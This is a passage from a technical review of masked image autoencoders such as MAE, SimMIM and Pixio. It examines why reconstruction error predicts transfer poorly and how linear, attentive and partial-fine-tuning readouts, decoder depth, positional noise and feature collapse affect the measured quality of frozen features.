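The result is 1 if all the features vary along a single line and $k$ if they spread equally over all $k$ directions. A very low value is a sign of collapse, where the encoder gives nearly the same output for every image. A high value is less informative, because the measure counts noise directions the same as signal directions. In the three-coordinate example, a feature that stores the third coordinate's noise and a feature that stores the shared signal both score 1.

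A small set of labelled examples can show whether features are useful when these measures can't. In the one-feature model of Medina Moreira and colleagues, the classifier needs labels only to learn which sign of the feature goes with which class. Predicted accuracy therefore approaches its limit after a few labelled examples, unless the feature is barely aligned with the signal. Real encoders output hundreds of features and need more labels, but training a probe on a frozen encoder still takes much less compute than full fine-tuning.

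The table sorts the comparisons by what differs between the models.

| What differs | Lower error as a guide to transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder size, data and training length, judged by held-out error | Fair, if the mask, target and small decoder stay fixed | Correlations of −0.54 to −0.91 across five tasks in the data-scaling runs of Xie and colleagues |
| The same, judged by training error | Weak, and misleading after overfitting | Correlations of −0.14 to −0.64 without overfitting, +0.17 to +0.75 with it |
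| Encoder depth on CIFAR-10 | Fair | Error fell and probe accuracy rose in the runs of Bisulco and colleagues |
| Decoder size | Weak to misleading | No gain from heavier heads in SimMIM; probes peaked at two to four decoder layers for Bisulco and colleagues |
| Training length without a mask | Misleading after an early peak | Held-out error kept improving while probes got worse for Medina Moreira and colleagues |
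| Activation function without a mask | Misleading | The linear unit of Conde Mendes and colleagues had the lowest error and chance accuracy |
| Masking ratio | Misleading | The lowest error, at 20%, gave the best result on neither task of Wei and Chen |
| Mask shape at a fixed ratio | Misleading | MAE's grid mask had a lower error and worse features than its random mask |
| Target | No common scale | Pixel and feature errors have different units, and the best target depended on the task for Lu and colleagues |

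## Whether useful information is missing or hard to read out

Poor masks and small decoders lower accuracy more on the linear probe than after fine-tuning. MAE's grid mask, for example, reduced probe accuracy far more than fine-tuned accuracy. A low probe score can mean that the encoder discarded the information that distinguishes the classes, or that the features still hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

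A feature can contain useful information that a linear probe cannot fully read out. Suppose a feature $z$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and an image shows a dog exactly when $|z|>0.5$. A linear probe can only set a threshold on $z$, and the best threshold gives 75% accuracy. Adding two units that compute $\max(z,0)$ and $\max(-z,0)$ lets the probe use their sum, $|z|$, which raises accuracy to 100% without changing the encoder.

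### Telling the two cases apart

Let $h=f(x)$ be the features of a frozen encoder and $E(g)$ the classification error of a readout $g$ that receives only $h$. A larger family of readouts can only lower the best error:

$$\min_{g\ \text{linear}}E(g)\ \ \ge\ \min_{g\ \text{small network}}E(g)\ \ \ge\ \min_{\text{any }g}E(g)$$

Features lack information about the classes only to the extent that even the best possible readout would make errors. Nobody can compute that minimum error from a finite number of labels. But if a small network predicts the classes well from frozen features, the information must be in them. If it fails, a better readout might still succeed.

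Full fine-tuning can't show whether useful information is missing from the pretrained features or just hard to read out, because it also changes the early layers, which can then extract from the pixels what the features lacked. In He and colleagues' comparison, ViT-Base reached 82.3% on ImageNet from random weights and 83.6% after MAE pretraining, so most of the fine-tuned accuracy is not evidence about the pretrained features. A very large readout has the same problem. An encoder that outputs the raw pixels loses no information, and training a large network on top of it is ordinary supervised training. An informative experiment would use a small readout and test the same readout on a second encoder as a control.

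### Tuning only the last blocks

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the last few of ViT-Large's 24 blocks on ImageNet labels and kept the earlier blocks frozen.

| Trainable part of the encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5% |
| Half of the last block | 79.1% |
| The last block | 81.0% |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9% |

The "half" is the block's MLP, a two-layer network that processes each token separately. Training it closes about half of the accuracy gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning, and training one complete block closes two thirds. Training four or six blocks brings accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning. Much of what the linear probe missed was therefore already present in the frozen part of the encoder.

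Fine-tuning the MLP of a ViT-Large block trains about 8.4 million weights, compared with 1 million for the linear classifier, so accuracy would probably improve somewhat with any encoder. The control is MoCo v3, a contrastive method, which beats MAE on the linear probe. MAE leads once at least one block is trainable, and by 2.6 points with four. He and colleagues conclude that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger as nonlinear features.

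MAE also outperformed MoCo v3 on other tasks, as it did in partial fine-tuning but not in the probe. With ViT-Large and full fine-tuning, MAE scored 53.3 on COCO detection, while MoCo v3 and an encoder pretrained on ImageNet's labels both scored 49.3. On ADE20K segmentation, MAE scored 53.6 and MoCo v3 scored 49.1.

### Why the decoder's depth shows up in the probe

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" (He et al., 2022) varied the number of decoder blocks while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. The number of blocks mainly affects how easily information can be read out of the encoder's last layer.

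| Decoder blocks | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

This fits He and colleagues' explanation that the encoder's last layers specialize in reconstruction, which hurts linear probing but not fine-tuning. A one-block decoder makes the problem worse. It can pass information from the visible patches to the mask tokens only once before outputting pixels, so the encoder's last blocks have to prepare the details needed for the output.

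Yang and colleagues tested MAE's encoder block by block and found the best features well before the last block, which supports this account. In the 32-block ViT-Huge, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 51.1% at block 16, 62.1% at block 24 and 55.0% at the last block. A linear segmentation head on ADE20K scored 38.4 at block 20 and 35.1 at the last block.

They then pretrained ViT-Huge on ImageNet-21K with decoders of several sizes. Increasing the decoder's depth from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8% and the ADE20K score from 35.8 to 40.4. A decoder can also be too large. When its width was 768 instead of 512, accuracy was 58.3% with 16 blocks but only 32.0% with 48, perhaps because a decoder of that size does processing that the encoder would otherwise learn to do.

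One of their failed attempts fits the explanation less well. They gave the decoder features from four stages of the encoder, which should have freed the last blocks from carrying low-level detail if they do so only because the decoder has no other source for it. The gains were marginal and inconsistent, although Fu and colleagues had credited a similar change with part of CrossMAE's improvement.

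### Reading patches instead of an average

MAE's loss applies to patches and does not train a summary of the whole image. But researchers evaluating the features need a single vector per image. They usually use the average of the patch features or the *class token*, an extra token that the encoder processes along with the patches.

The class token is a poor summary of the image in a masked model. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) measured where the token's attention goes. In MAE the token attends largely to itself and spreads the rest almost evenly over the 196 patches. The entropy of that spread stays close to its maximum of 5.27, so a background patch counts about as much as a patch on the object. In contrastive models the entropy falls in the later blocks as the token concentrates on fewer patches. Fine-tuning MAE on labels also lowers the entropy.

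Their remedy is a weighted average of the patch features $z_i$, with weights from a linear function $t$:

$$z=\sum_i s_i z_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{t(z_i)}}{\sum_j e^{t(z_j)}}$$

For ViT-Base, $t$ adds 769 trainable numbers to a classifier that has 769,000. Because $t$ doesn't transform the features, any gain comes from choosing patches. MAE's ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.8% with the class token to 71.6% with $t$, and SimMIM's rose from 51.5% to 62.8%. MoCo v3 stayed at 75.1%.

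The gains were larger on datasets where the classes differ in small details. MAE's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.9% on 200 bird species and from 31.8% to 58.8% on car models. The standard readout had diluted the information from the few patches that distinguish the classes.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* extends the idea to several weighted averages at once. Let $X$ hold one patch feature per column. Each of $M$ learned query vectors $u_j$ produces its own weights, and a learned matrix $W_j$ compresses the resulting average:

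$$a_j=\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j),\qquad y_j=W_jXa_j$$

A linear classifier then uses all the $y_j$. On MAE's ViT-Base, accuracy is about 72% with one weighted average and 75.1% with twelve. In the example images, different queries focus on different parts of an animal, such as the tail, beak and feet. Queries whose weights fall on the labelled object contribute more to accuracy.

The benchmark covers many published encoders. The fine-tuned scores in the table below come from each method's own paper, and the other scores come from one common procedure. BEiT v2 and CAPI are masked models that predict codes or clusters instead of pixels. DINO does not use masked prediction, and iBOT adds masked prediction to DINO's objective.

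| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Base | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM, ViT-Base | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| BEiT v2, ViT-Base | 74.8% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| DINO, ViT-Base | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| iBOT, ViT-Base | 77.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| MAE, ViT-Large | 58.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| CAPI, ViT-Large | 76.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | not reported |

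At ViT-Base, DINO leads MAE by 30.0 points with nearest neighbours, 9.6 with a linear probe and 2.2 with an attentive probe, but MAE leads by 0.8 after fine-tuning. Both probes use the same frozen encoders, so at least three quarters of the linear-probe gap came from how the features were read out. SimMIM, whose decoder is a single linear layer, has the weakest frozen features in the table but nearly the best fine-tuned score at its size. This is an extreme case of what He and colleagues found with shallow decoders.

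Two-dimensional maps of a pretrained ViT-Base in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) suggest the same spread of information. Classes overlap in the early layers and separate in later ones, even for individual patch tokens. Such maps can exaggerate separation, so the probe scores are stronger evidence.

### Position as noise

Patch features of masked models also contain a strong signal unrelated to the image's content. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues ran PCA on the patch features of eight models in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026). In all six models trained with a masked objective, some of the leading components mainly reflected a patch's horizontal or vertical position. DINO and a model trained on labels did not show this pattern.

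They scored each component by comparing real photographs with synthetic noise images. At a given patch position, let $P$ be the share of photographs in which the component is positive and $Q$ the same share for noise images. The score is

$$s=\frac{2\,[PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the component has the same sign in every image, real or not, and 0 if the signs are always opposite. A component that is positive half the time in both sets scores 0.71. Every masked model had a component that scored at least 0.75, and neither of the two controls did. That is only slightly above 0.71, and two controls are few, but the maps of the components show the difference clearly.

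The finding holds for both pixel targets and feature targets, since a network that must predict what belongs at a position benefits from tracking positions. This positional signal harms nearest-neighbour tests on patches because it makes patches from the same corner of unrelated photographs look alike. A trained linear layer can learn to give the positional directions little weight. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues instead subtract the high-scoring components with a fixed matrix, which needs no training. This improved object segmentation and nearest-neighbour results for all the masked models. Removing variance cannot add information, so the information that improved these results was already in the features.

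### Masks as pairs of views

A separate line of theory explains both why masked prediction groups similar images together and why the resulting features can be hard for a linear probe to use. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2022 conference paper, starts from the fact that two different visible views can share the same hidden content. For example, photographs of two cars might each have a wheel and a strip of road hidden. If the hidden parts match, the network has to produce the same output from both visible views. Contrastive learning would call these views a *positive pair* and train their features to agree directly, whereas in masked pretraining the agreement is a side effect of reconstruction.

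The argument has three steps. Let $x_1$ be a visible view, $x_2$ its hidden complement and $h=g\circ f$ the encoder followed by the decoder. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2a^\top b$, so a lower squared error means a larger product between output and target. Next, Zhang and colleagues replace the target by the decoder's best reconstruction of it, at a cost $\varepsilon(g)$, the smallest error that the decoder allows in ordinary autoencoding. Finally, the inequality $2\operatorname{tr}(B^\top C)\le\lVert B\rVert^2+\lVert C\rVert^2$ replaces products between outputs and targets with products between outputs that share a target:

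$$\mathcal L\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x_1,x_1^+}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big]-\varepsilon(g)+\text{const}$$

The pair $(x_1,x_1^+)$ consists of two visible views drawn for the same hidden view. The loss can be low only if the outputs for such pairs agree.

Taken literally, the pairs hardly exist, because two photographs practically never have identical pixels in 147 hidden patches. A visible view is then paired only with itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real patches don't repeat, so they convert patches to discrete codes and count overlaps between hidden views. The bound also applies to the decoder's outputs. Extending it to the encoder's features requires assuming that the decoder doesn't stretch or shrink any distance by more than a fixed factor. The theorem therefore formalizes an effect that real images show only approximately.

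The approximate version can still help explain the effect of the masking ratio. Hiding more of each image makes visible views from different images more likely to be linked. This helps group images of the same class, but it also makes links between different classes more common. On 2,000 images from ImageNet-100 with five masks each, the weighted sum of the two effects was lowest at a ratio of about 0.8, near MAE's default.

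### Collapsed dimensions

Agreement alone has a trivial solution in which every image gets the same features. Reconstruction rules that out, because constant features give a constant prediction, and the loss then can't fall below the variance of the hidden pixels. Features can still undergo *dimensional collapse*, a milder failure in which they vary along only a few of the available directions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a masked autoencoder can reconstruct images perfectly even when all its features lie on one line. Their dataset has $N$ images, each consisting of one patch repeated $K$ times, with a different patch for each image. Any visible patch therefore identifies the image. The encoder can output $Q_iv$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $Q_i$ is a number unique to image $i$, and a flexible decoder can map each number back to its image with zero error.

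The whole image can be recovered from $Q_i$, so these features lose no information, but they are very hard to read linearly. A linear classifier on a single number can give each class at most one interval, so it fails if the numbers for cats and dogs alternate. RankMe would give these features its minimum value of 1.

In real training the collapse is partial. On ImageNet-100, the number of directions that MAE's features effectively use fell as pretraining went on. Zhang and colleagues countered this with a *uniformity* term, which penalizes similarity between the features of independently chosen views $x_1$ and $x_1^-$:

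$$\mathcal L_{\text{U}}=\mathcal L+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(f(x_1)^\top f(x_1^-))^2\big]$$

The expectation equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[ff^\top]$. For features of length 1, it is 1 if they all lie on one line and $1/k$ if they spread evenly over $k$ dimensions, so penalizing it directly encourages features to use more directions. The following results use $\lambda=0.01$.

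| Dataset and encoder | Linear probe, MAE | With uniformity | Fine-tuned, MAE | With uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 61.7% | 70.2% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Base | 61.2% | 67.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Large | 64.4% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 55.4% | 58.5% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Large | 62.2% | 65.8% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

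Probe accuracy improved in every case, but accuracy after fine-tuning on the same dataset did not change. This is expected if the term mostly rearranges information instead of adding it. The results of fine-tuning on other datasets are less clear, because accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.4% on iNaturalist 2021 but by half a point or less on bird species and car models.

The ImageNet runs lasted only 200 epochs. The published MAE ViT-Base, trained for 1,600 epochs, reaches 67.7% on the linear probe without a uniformity term, so longer training raised accuracy about four times as much as the term did. It is unknown whether the two gains add up. The term's weight also needs careful tuning, since $\lambda=0.1$ lowered accuracy on the ImageNet-100 probe to 45.1%.

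Zhang and colleagues made another change in the same paper that is relevant to the interpolation shortcut. They weighted each hidden patch by its reconstruction error raised to the power 1.5, so patches that the network already fills in easily count for less. Probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 55.4% to 58.6%, about as much as with the uniformity term.

### Whether pixel targets are to blame

In the table of readouts, BEiT v2, which predicts codes, leads MAE, which predicts pixels, by 11.3 points on the linear probe, 6.1 with attentive probing and 1.4 after fine-tuning. A better readout shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. These results suggest that predicting pixels may make features harder to read, but they don't isolate that effect. BEiT v2's codes come from a network trained to reproduce the features of CLIP, so part of its advantage comes from CLIP's training on hundreds of millions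 of captioned images.

A fairer comparison for MAE is with a model that makes its own targets, such as I-JEPA. With the selective average of Przewięźlikowski and colleagues, I-JEPA's ViT-Huge scored 79.2% on ImageNet and MAE's ViT-Huge scored 78.1%. On the finer classification tasks, they compared I-JEPA's ViT-Huge with MAE's much smaller ViT-Base.

| Dataset | MAE, ViT-Base | I-JEPA, ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|
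| Bird species | 65.9% | 59.9% |
| Car models | 58.8% | 42.7% |
| Pet breeds | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Food | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet with 1% of the labels | 48.3% | 70.9% |

The smaller pixel model performs much better on birds and cars, which fits the view that pixel prediction preserves fine detail. It performs much worse when labels are scarce.

CAPI (*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, 2025) provides stronger evidence for feature prediction. Its training hides 65% of the image in a block pattern and uses a 12-block predictor. CAPI's ViT-Large scores 4.3 points higher than MAE's under attentive probing, but the mask, predictor and target all differ from MAE's, so the comparison doesn't show that the target caused the gain. When Xie and Alanwar changed the target and kept the mask fixed, pixels worked better for some mask shapes and features for others.

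CAPI's features are also hard to read out. On bird species classification, a plain average of its patches gave 25.9% accuracy and a selective average gave 79.7%, a larger gain than MAE's. Scattered information and positional noise therefore seem to come from masked prediction itself, whether or not the model predicts pixels.

In a linear analysis, Van Assel and colleagues found that predicting features is preferable to reconstructing inputs such as pixels when the inputs contain large irrelevant variation, because reconstruction then depends more on the choice of augmentation to suppress that variation. The third coordinate in the three-coordinate example, which has a variance of 9, is this kind of variation.

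### The strongest recent case for pixels

Yang and colleagues' model, Pixio, keeps MAE's pixel target but changes nearly everything else. It uses larger mask blocks, a decoder with 32 blocks instead of 8, and an encoder with eight class tokens instead of one. An earlier Pixio model computes the reconstruction error of each of the 2 billion web images, and a filter is more likely to drop images that are easy to reconstruct, such as product photographs.

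Yang and colleagues trained a 631-million-weight encoder to match the features of the largest encoder, which has 5.4 billion weights. In most comparisons, they tested the smaller encoder against an 841-million-weight DINOv3 encoder made in a similar way from a larger one.

| Frozen encoder, linear readout | MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, indoor scenes (NYUv2) | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
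| Depth error, driving scenes (KITTI) | 4.419 | 4.944 | 3.494 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 70.8 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

These readouts are linear, so a weighted sum of the pixel-trained features is enough to estimate distance, and it does so much better than a weighted sum of DINOv3's features. Even the original MAE beats DINOv3 on the driving scenes. On a set of robot-control tasks, Pixio averaged 78.4 and DINOv3 75.3. However, DINOv3 stays ahead on some depth benchmarks when the whole network is trainable.

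Image classification is the exception. Pixio trails DINOv3 on the ImageNet linear probe, but the gap narrows substantially when the last block is also trained. Yang and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training data includes ImageNet, repeated until it makes up 10% of the data, while Pixio's does not deliberately include it.

An ablation partly supports them. They pretrained the same ViT-Huge design on different collections, with the same number of images seen. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 77.2% after pretraining on ImageNet and 59.5% after the web images, though the web images gave the lower depth error (0.321 against 0.395). A pixel-trained encoder can therefore match DINO's 76.1% on this test, the most demanding one, if it is larger and its training images resemble the test images.

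In the ablations, the original MAE design and the revised one both predict pixels and were trained on the same 2 billion images. The original reached 37.9% with nearest neighbours and the revised one 59.5%. On ADE20K, they scored 37.2 and 46.8. Most of MAE's weakness on these tests therefore came from its mask, decoder and summary token rather than its pixel target.

The clearest example of a readout effect is that increasing the number of class tokens from one to four raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%. Segmentation, which depends on the patch features, only rose from 44.5 to 44.8, and depth error went from 0.358 to 0.360. The patch features were about as informative as before, but the encoder had more room to collect their information.

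### Failures that a better readout leaves in place

MAE trails DINO on ImageNet mostly because its features are hard to read out. That explains only part of SimMIM's gap, because its ViT-Base is still 12.7 points behind DINO with an attentive probe. Fine-tuning closes the gap, but it can also relearn missing information from the pixels, so the published scores don't show how much information SimMIM's pretrained features lack.

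Scarce labels are harder to overcome. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 images per class, selective averaging raised the accuracy of MAE's ViT-Base from 39.1% to 48.3%, while BEiT v2 reached 69.0%. Information in the features is of little use to someone with a thousand labelled images if extracting it takes a million.

A bad mask can also lower scores on a more lenient test, since very light masking and MAE's 75% block mask still did so after full fine-tuning. He and colleagues reported partial fine-tuning only for the default random mask, so it is unknown how much an attentive probe or one trainable block would reduce the grid mask's larger drop in linear-probe score.
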